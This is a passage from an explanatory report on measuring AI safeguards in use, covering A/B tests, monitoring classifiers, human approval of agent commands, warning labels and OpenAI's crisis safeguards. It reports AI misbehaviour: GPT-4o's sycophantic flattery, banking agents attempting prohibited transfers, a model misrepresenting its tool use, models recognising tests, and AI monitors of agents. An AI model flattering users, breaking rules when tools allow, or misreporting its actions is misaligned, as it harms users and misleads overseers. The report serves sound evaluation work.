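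Testers also have good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of a bypass would help people use it. GAO withheld its prompts, and FAR.AI published a redacted report while offering the complete one to governments, developers and established researchers. But secrecy can slow repairs. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes a letter in which Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

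A developer could disclose much more without giving any method away. It could publish how many people tested the system, their experience, the hours they spent, what counted as success, and every result, including the failures. Customers would still find it hard to compare companies because, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work.

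### When attackers can go elsewhere

Timm and colleagues warn that people can try another model when one refuses them. This affects both the harm and the calculation in the safety case. In the invented example, the expected harm with no assistant was $18 million a year. If attackers can use a competitor's assistant that is just as capable and has no effective safeguards, the expected harm is already $350 million before the developer releases anything.

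The developer's own assistant adds no harm relative to this new baseline, with or without safeguards, so the developer's safety case would succeed even if it removed every filter. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to protect its model, and the yearly harm would stay at $350 million. If they all used safeguards as strong as those in the example, the harm would be about $70 million.

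## Comparisons with live users

To find out whether fewer people lose money once a scam filter is running, a deployer has to compare customers who have the filter with similar customers who don't, because neither a fixed test nor a red team can show this.

Customers who are similar enough to compare are hard to find. Suppose a bank adds an optional scam warning to its chatbot, and the customers who switch it on lose less money to fraud. Cautious people are more likely to switch it on, and they would probably have lost less anyway. The bank could compare customers of the same age and income, but it has no record of how cautious they are.

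Random assignment avoids this problem. If a computer assigns each customer to a group at random, the groups will have roughly equal proportions of cautious people, and of people with any other trait, including traits nobody has thought of. The groups then differ only in the safeguard and by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce. Software companies usually call such an experiment an A/B test. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, uses that term interchangeably with "controlled experiment". An abstract on ExP Platform, a website about online experiments, describes companies such as Google and Microsoft running hundreds of these tests at a time, each on millions of users.

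Randomisation works less well when the groups affect each other. Suppose a deployer gives a filter to half its accounts, and each half would have 20 scam losses without it. The filter blocks 10 of the 20 in its half, but 6 of those 10 fraudsters open new accounts until they get one without the filter. The filtered half now has 10 losses and the other half has 26, so the filter seems to prevent 62% of losses. Total losses have fallen only 10%, from 40 to 36. If every account had the filter and the fraudsters had nowhere else to go, the reduction would be 50%. The deployer could assign whole countries instead of accounts, which makes switching harder but leaves far fewer units to compare.

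### Four designs

| Design | What the deployer does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Gives the safeguard to a random half of users, often for a few weeks | The effect on anything the deployer records for both groups | Misses slow effects and anything nobody records |
| Holdout group | Gives the safeguard to everyone except a small random group, for months | Whether the effect lasts as people get used to the safeguard or learn to avoid it | Leaves some people without the safeguard for a long time |
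| Staged rollout | Gives the safeguard to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Serious faults, before they reach everyone | Measures the effect well only if chance decides who goes first |
| Silent running | Runs a filter on real conversations and records what it would have blocked | How often the filter triggers, and how many harmless messages it would block | Cannot show what people do when a filter blocks them |

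Running a filter silently tests it on the mix of questions customers actually ask, which testers can only guess before release. The pharmacy chain could run a new filter silently for a week and have pharmacists read the messages it flagged. To find out what the filter misses, they would also need to read a sample of the messages it did not flag.

A deployer can also combine silent running with an A/B test by running the filter on both groups but letting it block messages in only one. In the first section's invented example, a scam filter reduced losses from 40 to 30 per million conversations, but 20 of the losses in each case came from requests that the filter did not recognise. Blocking could not affect those 20, so the deployer can leave them out by following only the people whose messages the filter flagged. It then compares 20 losses with 10. The difference is still 10, but the margin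 of error is about a third smaller.

### When withholding a safeguard is unethical

In that design, the deployer knowingly lets through requests that its own filter has recognised as scams. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they give some patients a placebo, and they usually justify it on the grounds that they don't know which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Confidence in a treatment isn't enough to show that withholding it would harm patients. In CAST, patients given a placebo were less likely to die than those given drugs to suppress extra heartbeats, though a doctor in 1987 who was sure that suppressing them saved lives might have thought it cruel to put patients in the placebo group.

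Withholding a safeguard is easiest to defend when the safeguard is unproven and the harm is mild or reversible, or when the deployer cannot give it to everyone at once. In the last case, a lottery is a fair way to decide who gets it first.

Withholding a safeguard from some users is much harder to defend when there are strong grounds to think it prevents deaths. The pharmacy chain should not switch off its check for lethal doses in half its shops to count poisonings. It could still compare two versions of the check, or keep the check everywhere and add another safeguard in a random half of the shops. And if a silent filter flags a message from someone who seems about to take an overdose, the chain has to respond, even though that spoils the comparison.

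Patients in a medical trial normally agree to take part, whereas most chatbot users don't know that they are in an A/B test. A deployer therefore has less right to expose its users to risk. It should at least decide beforehand what results would make it stop the test early.

### The GPT-4o update

A well-run A/B test can still lead a company to the wrong decision if it measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with the GPT-4o update that some of the company's testers had doubts about.

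In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model, and OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness every few months. The company usually tested many small changes separately, then combined them and evaluated the resulting model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers on several measures, known as reward signals, and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger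 and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's offline evaluations, the fixed tests it runs before release, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by measures such as their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

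OpenAI had to decide whether to delay the update based only on the testers' doubts. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

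OpenAI may well have been right that users liked the new model. A larger A/B test would have made the company more certain of that, but it would not have shown whether the model was sycophantic. Suppose an update wins such a test 60% of the time if it really helps users and 90% of the time if it merely flatters them. Someone who considers the two kinds of update equally likely should respond to a win by lowering the probability that the update really helps from 50% to 40%. A company that doesn't consider flattery will instead become more confident that the update helps, and a more precise test will increase that confidence.

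The test was also not fully independent of the model's training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. The CAST investigators avoided this problem by counting deaths instead of extra heartbeats.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) argues that AI researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to assume nothing is missing. He rejects the theory that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose. He sympathizes somewhat with the company's dilemma, since models often seem odd in ways that testers struggle to pin down. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. If such doubts were common, holding back every update testers disliked would have been a poor rule, even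 though it would have worked this time.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it promised to announce even small updates from then on.

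### How often good ideas work

Software companies have run enough A/B tests to know roughly how often their staff are right. In a presentation on experiments at Microsoft, Kohavi and Dmitriev (2016) report that about a third of the ideas tested produced a significant improvement, a third made no significant difference and a third made things significantly worse. Teams had built these features expecting them to be useful.

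Success is rarer in products that companies have already spent years improving. Kohavi (2022) gives success rates of 15% for Microsoft's search engine Bing, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. *Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021), which recommends that schools and universities adopt similar methods, adds that the effort needed to program an idea is not strongly related to its value.

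A low success rate also makes a positive result less trustworthy. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really work. With the usual standards, its tests will detect about 80 of those 100. Of the 900 that don't work, about 2.5% (22 or 23) will look like significant improvements by chance. So about 22% of the apparent successes are false, which matches Kohavi's figure for companies with a 10% success rate. At Microsoft's success rate of 33%, 5.9% of apparent successes are false.

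Real improvements may also be smaller than they first appear. In *A/B Testing Replication Crisis*, Kohavi describes a project that ran 10 large tests of four popular kinds of design change. Its organisers expected earlier claims to be exaggerated, but were still surprised by how small the effects were.

These figures don't apply directly to safeguards, because most of the experiments measured clicks, sales and similar outcomes on websites that already worked well. A company that puts its first filter on an unprotected chatbot has more room for improvement than Bing did, and a sandbox that makes a deletion impossible is more likely to work than a new button colour. But a deployer adding a fifth layer of protection may have as little left to gain as Airbnb's search team. An experiment on a safeguard can also show no effect because the harm is too rare for a test of that size to detect.

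Experienced people with detailed knowledge of a product were wrong about most of their own ideas, and often about whether a change would help or hurt, and this finding does carry over to safeguards. Deployers get much less feedback about safeguards than these companies got about sales, so they have no obvious reason to expect their judgement to be better. A deployer that is 90% sure a new warning will work, but hasn't tested it yet, should probably lower that number.

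### Whether people catch the AI's mistakes

Many deployers rely on a person to approve what an AI system does. Researchers can safely test this safeguard by planting an error and seeing who notices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such study. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve individual actions. Users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to look harder at some decisions than others.

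To find out how users would respond to an unsafe request, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour was under study, and approving the command had no real effect. They blocked it 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

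The results also show that a second safeguard can add little. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking real projects. A programmer whose database was at risk might read more carefully, but would also see many more requests over a year. Even if real users caught three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

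Anthropic's other comparison is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Experts make similar mistakes when they have reason to trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced inexperienced radiologists' accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that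 experience reduces the problem without removing it, but the AI was simulated and made more errors than a hospital would probably accept, so these figures don't predict accuracy in a clinic.

Training may not remove it either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly gave them access to either error-free ChatGPT advice or advice with serious errors inserted, and those with the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites another study, in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

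Making the AI more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) tested whether people could tell when face recognition software had wrongly matched two faces. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer false matches, but the share that reviewers caught fell by more than half compared with lower settings. The system as a whole may still improve. Suppose a lenient setting produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 60, while a strict one produces 10 and they catch 2. The number that get through falls from 40 to 8, although the reviewers now contribute very little.

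Human review sometimes seems to work well. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial in which cardiologists working with a medical model called AMIE made fewer errors overall, and reports that they identified most of the model's hallucinations. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but that figure excludes any they missed. They were also reviewing complex cases one at a time in their own field, which is very different from approving dozens of commands in an afternoon.

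### Explanations and extra thinking

A deployer might try to help reviewers by having the AI explain its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested this with an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Participants followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice 61.8% of the time when they saw only the advice, 63.9% when they also saw explanations, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice based on each type of data.

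Scores rose because participants had become more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. Across the whole experiment, they overrode 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. Someone who always followed the AI, without reading anything, would have scored 75%, above the average in every group. An explanation that raises scores this way would lower them if the AI were usually wrong.

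Measures that make people think for themselves have a better record. According to earlier research summarized in *Is That Clear?* (2026), prompting people to deliberate and making it more worthwhile to check an answer can both reduce over-reliance. Showing sources can help people reject incorrect answers, while explanations can make people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. People tend to like the prompts to deliberate less, so a deployer that used user ratings to choose between these designs could easily keep the wrong one.

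### Warnings and labels

A warning is one of the simplest safeguards to add and to test. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed ambiguous cases and then saw a diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with theirs. A random half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

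The title is more definite than the data justify. The confidence interval is consistent with the warning halving the odds that a student would change a diagnosis, or more than doubling them. The students also rarely followed the AI in the first place, so the warning had little over-reliance to correct.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, in which 2,610 people used a chatbot designed to take their side to discuss a real personal conflict. A randomly chosen quarter saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners. The banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The other two warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These warnings reduced trust and made the chatbot seem less objective, but did not reliably make people less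 sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship.

The effects were all small. The stronger banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the change in objectivity was statistically significant, but the two effects are too close in size to show that the labels affected one and not the other. The trial does rule out a large effect on people's belief that they were in the right. Judging the labels by how much users trust the chatbot would still be a mistake, since that improves more than the outcomes that matter. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a similar result, in which a warning-style intervention lowered general trust in AI but not the influence of specific false claims.

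A label can make a chatbot less persuasive if it gives people new information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the label also revealed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and quoted its instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

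At least 98% of the participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them almost no new information. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI, but it doesn't require them to disclose that they are meant to persuade. The fuller label might become less effective once people have seen it many times, and it depends on the deployer telling the truth. It's also unclear how much harm this label prevented, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds.

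### Reminders and breaks

Some deployers use reminders to change how much people use a chatbot, or their frame of mind when they use it. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that in August 2025 ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions, and that OpenAI measures its success by return visits instead of time spent. Using return visits removes an incentive to prolong conversations, but it can't show whether the reminders help, because someone who has become dependent on the chatbot will also come back.

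A randomised study of a much stronger measure suggests that using a chatbot less could do some good. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Their general wellbeing and the time they spent working did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 of the 625 users answered that survey.

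The study shows what happens when people stop, but a reminder may not get anyone to stop for more than five minutes. To test the reminder, OpenAI would have to show it to some users chosen at random, then compare them with users who didn't see it, both by counting their messages and by asking about their lives.

New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius argues that these reminders could make an isolated person feel even more alone. Her argument is plausible, but neither it nor the lawmakers' assumption that the reminders help comes from a trial. A trial could settle the question, but it would have to look at isolated users separately, because an average over all users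 could hide harm to the people the laws are meant to protect.

### Before and after

When a deployer has no control group, it usually compares the period before it added a safeguard with the period after. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a browser extension that showed warnings to people using ChatGPT or Claude, and compared a week with visible warnings to a week without them. According to the study, any difference might have come from a change in what people used the chatbots for, or from their growing awareness that someone was studying chatbot risks. Randomly choosing half the participants to see the warnings in the first week would have dealt with much of this problem.

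Deployers can also be misled when they add a safeguard just after a bad month, such as March in the earlier example, with its nine complaints. The next month will usually be closer to the average even if the safeguard does nothing, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose the pharmacy chain has 100 shops, and the chatbot in each shop makes an average of 4 serious errors a month. The shops are equally safe, but the monthly numbers vary by chance. In any month, about 11 shops will have 7 or more errors, and those shops will average about 7.8. If the chain installs an ineffective filter in them, their average will still fall to about 4 the following month, and the filter will seem to have prevented nearly half the errors.

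In practice, some shops probably are worse than others, so their figures won't fall all the way back. A simple formula covers both cases:

expected next figure = average + r × (spike − average)

Here r is the correlation between one month's figures and the next month's across the shops. If the differences between shops are pure chance, r is 0 and the expected figure is 4. If half of the variation is lasting, r is 0.5 and the expected figure is 4 + 0.5 × 3.8 = 5.9, so a useless filter would still appear to prevent about a quarter of the errors.

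Regression to the mean also exaggerates the effect of a filter that works. If the shops are equally safe and the filter prevents 25% of errors, the average falls from 7.8 to 3. The chain would see a 62% reduction and might buy more filters with money it should have spent on pharmacists.

A before-and-after comparison can still be convincing when the change is large, immediate and easy to trace. OpenAI could see without a control group that restoring the earlier GPT-4o had removed the new model's flattery. For slower or smaller changes, the chain would need to compare longer periods and leave out the month that prompted the filter. Better still, it could install the filter in a random half of the 11 worst shops and compare them with the other half the following month, since both halves would regress to the mean by about the same amount.

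## Monitoring of systems in use

An A/B test usually ends within weeks, but a deployer may run a system for years while its customers, its attackers and the model all change. To follow what happens in that time it needs a monitor, a person or program that inspects a system's activity while it is in use. The pharmacy chain could monitor its chatbot in six steps:

1. Log each conversation, along with the model version and any filter that acted on it.
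2. Sample the log. A program can read all of it, but pharmacists can read only a small part.
3. Classify the sampled conversations with a program that flags the ones that look harmful.
4. Send the flagged conversations to pharmacists, who decide which ones really are harmful.
5. Estimate how many harmful conversations occur per million.
6. Change the safeguard if the rate is too high, then measure again.

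A mistake early in this list limits every step after it. If the log omits the model version, for example, deployers can't tell whether a rise in harmful answers began with an update.

The large developers use AI models to review much of the activity they monitor. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews tens of millions of interactions by the coding agents OpenAI uses internally. The model flags actions that depart from what the user wanted or break company policy.

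### Who sees what

The developer of the pharmacy chain's model may see traffic from many companies at once, but it doesn't see the pharmacy's records and may not know whether the person asking about a dose is a nurse or a parent. The chain sees only its own application, including what customers bought and whether they complained, so it can't tell whether other companies are having the same trouble with the model.

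Neither of them usually sees what the customer did next. If she takes the wrong dose and ends up in hospital, the hospital records the harm but probably doesn't know that a chatbot was involved.

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) suggest that a product's developer should track changes in the model's behaviour, while the organisation that adopts the product should check whether staff and patients are using it safely. Most of these researchers work for Google, which is itself a developer. They would like monitoring to eventually cover patients' health, but warn that each organisation keeps its own data and that combining the records raises technical and privacy problems.

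### Why most alerts are false

Harmful conversations are usually rare, and this makes even a good classifier produce mostly false alarms. Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that flags 95% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
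| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of about 10,100 alerts, 95 are correct, or fewer than 1 in 100. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each alert will need about 336 hours to find them. She may also start to skim, because nearly everything she reads is harmless.

Making the classifier more sensitive would barely help, because it misses only five harmful conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more. About 1,000 false alarms would remain, and 1 alert in 12 would be correct. But a classifier that flags fewer harmless conversations usually misses more harmful ones.

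The chain could instead pass the flagged conversations to a second, slower classifier. If the second classifier keeps 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, the pharmacists have about 590 conversations to read, and 1 in 7 is harmful. The chain would also miss roughly ten more harmful conversations.

How many false alarms a deployer can accept depends on what it does after an alert. If the chain closed every flagged account, it would shut out almost 10,000 innocent customers, but most of them would hardly notice if the chatbot only added a line about when to ring a pharmacist.

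The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the amount of harm. A manager who reports that 1% of conversations were harmful, because the classifier flagged 1%, overstates the rate by a factor of 100. Comparing one month with the next can also mislead. If customers begin asking about a new medicine and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the chain gets 1,000 more alerts, which is ten times the total number of harmful conversations.

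### Looking for the misses

By reading all the alerts, the pharmacists learn that 95 were right, but not that the classifier missed 5 conversations. The alerts would look the same if it had missed 905. As with a filter running silently, the pharmacists can estimate the misses only by reading conversations the classifier did not flag.

If the classifier had missed 905 harmful conversations, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain 9 of them on average, so the chain would almost certainly discover the failure. If the classifier had missed only 5, the sample would probably contain none. By the rule of three, finding none in 10,000 means there could still be about 300 misses among all the unflagged conversations. The chain could then claim only that its classifier catches at least a quarter of the harmful conversations, although it actually catches 95%. To lower the upper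 bound from 300 misses to 5, the pharmacists would have to read nearly 600,000 conversations.

Deployers can do better than a purely random sample by reading more of the conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, and giving each of these less weight in the total to correct for oversampling. If 4 of the 5 harmful conversations the classifier missed are among the 50,000 that scored highest below the cut-off, a sample of 5,000 from that group will contain 0.4 misses on average, compared with 0.025 in a random sample of the same size. Deployers still need to read some lower-scoring conversations, because a classifier can give a very low score to a kind of harm it wasn't trained to recognise.

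Planting known examples in the traffic is easier, but shows only how well the classifier catches examples like those.

### Recording what a safeguard blocked

Monitoring can also cover harm that a safeguard prevented. When a sandbox stops a coding agent from deleting a database, the customer is unharmed, so the deployer may see no reason to record the attempt.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, show what such a deployer would miss. They put two openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in charge of transfers at a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The software blocked prohibited transfers and recorded the attempts in some runs, and let the transfers through in others. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of the runs with blocking and completed one in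 41% of the runs without it.

Yu and colleagues treat the gap between 82% and 41% as violations that the block suppressed. That can't be right, because the 41% comes from runs in which the software blocked nothing. But their main point doesn't depend on the gap. With the block switched on, no prohibited transfer went through, so a bank that logged only completed transfers would have recorded no violations, even though the model tried to break the rules four times out of five.

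Testing only the models' text answers would not have warned the bank either. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them in 63% of the plainest requests. According to the study's abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but Mistral's answers broke the rules in up to 18% of cases. The study covers one task and two fairly old models, and most of its requests put pressure on the model, so the percentages don't predict how often a current agent would break the rules in a real bank.

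The number of attempts matters because no block is perfect. If a sandbox fails once in every 100 attempts, an agent that makes 200 attempts a month will do damage about twice. If an update raises that to 2,000, the deployer should expect 20 failures a month, but could see the change in the log of attempts before most of them happened. The deployer would have to check that people weren't simply using the agent ten times as much.

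### Tests built from real conversations

Deployers can also use logs to write questions for the next evaluation, for example by collecting conversations that went badly. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* reports tests built around cases in which the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. Such tests are good for tracking progress on known faults, and OpenAI says that improving on tests derived from incidents with its long-running agents led to safer behaviour in production. But according to the system card, error rates on its difficult prompts don't represent average traffic.

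*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses real ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers take a random sample of conversations, remove the old model's last reply and have the new model write another. An AI grader then counts how many of the new replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same grader counts the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic, so the researchers can check the forecast.

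They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses OpenAI's difficult prompts, and the second assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

| What the researchers forecast | Result of the simulation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 13 large changes in prohibited content | Right in 12 | Difficult prompts, right in 7 |
| GPT-5.4's rates for 9 kinds of prohibited content | More accurate for 6 | Difficult prompts |
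| GPT-5.4's rates for all 20 kinds of misbehaviour | More accurate for 11 | Assuming no change |

The difficult prompts predicted whether a problem would get better or worse about as accurately as a coin toss, although OpenAI was using them in launch decisions. The simulation was clearly better at this, but its estimates of the rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If it forecast 10 cases per 100,000 replies, the actual number might be 15, which is close enough for many decisions.

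The simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change. Williams and colleagues stress that it did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But those cases were selected because the rate changed, so a forecast of no change was bound to do badly on them, and nobody knows before release which cases will change. The better argument for the simulation is that it can warn of a change, which an assumption of no change cannot do.

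The worst forecasting error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, not to changes in what users asked. If they are right, better engineering should reduce these errors.

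The study's results are somewhat less firm than they look, for two reasons. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they made those forecasts with software they had updated after the model's release. Also, an OpenAI model graded both the forecasts and the outcomes, so any kind of misbehaviour it fails to detect would be missing from both, and the forecast would seem accurate.

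The method largely avoids the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. However, the method can't reliably measure rare harms. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

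The study also found that rates of misbehaviour change even without a new release. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models, partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions. This is another reason not to attribute a single month of low rates to a new safeguard.

The forecasts don't cover companies that build on OpenAI's models. The researchers left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. The pharmacy chain would have to make its own forecast by replaying last month's conversations through the new model before switching to it.

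Outsiders without logs can forecast how often models misbehave by using WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that such forecasts came within a factor of three of the real rates on average. The errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains few conversations involving agents.

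### ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis

OpenAI's work on conversations about suicide shows what a company can learn from monitoring, and how much depends on who defines a good answer. In August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), prompted by what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that the company admitted its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones.

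A monitor that reads one message at a time can miss this, just as a single-prompt test can. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns about the problem and recommends judging the conversation as a whole. The paper is an argument without new data, but OpenAI's admission is a real example of the weakness it describes.

OpenAI then promised, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to introduce parental controls within a month. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to better recognise and support people in distress.

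On 27 October OpenAI published an estimate of how common these conversations are. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At such a low rate, small detection errors matter. If OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million, though people it missed would raise the true number. The estimate still shows that the problem affects far more people than a company could discover through complaints. It doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since many may have turned to it because they were already in distress.

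The same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the update had reduced responses that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* gives two results for suicide and self-harm. Unsuitable responses fell by about 65%, by OpenAI's internal figures, and clinicians who judged answers to difficult test cases found 52% fewer problems than with the older GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in further tests, the share of suicide-related responses that followed the rules rose from 77% to 91%.

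OpenAI wrote those rules with help from some of the people who checked the results. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* explains that the company measured compliance using expert review and its own detailed guides to good and bad answers. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards* reports that OpenAI's network of more than 170 clinicians both helped define the behaviour the company wanted and evaluated the model's responses, although KTNV calls the clinicians independent.

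Psychiatrists are the right people to grade the answers, and nothing suggests that they did so dishonestly. But a group that helped write the guides is less likely to notice what they leave out. If the guides recommend offering a helpline number, and people in crisis find that cold and stop talking, the model could score better while helping less. Clinicians who had no part in writing the guides, and didn't know which model wrote each answer, would be more likely to catch this.

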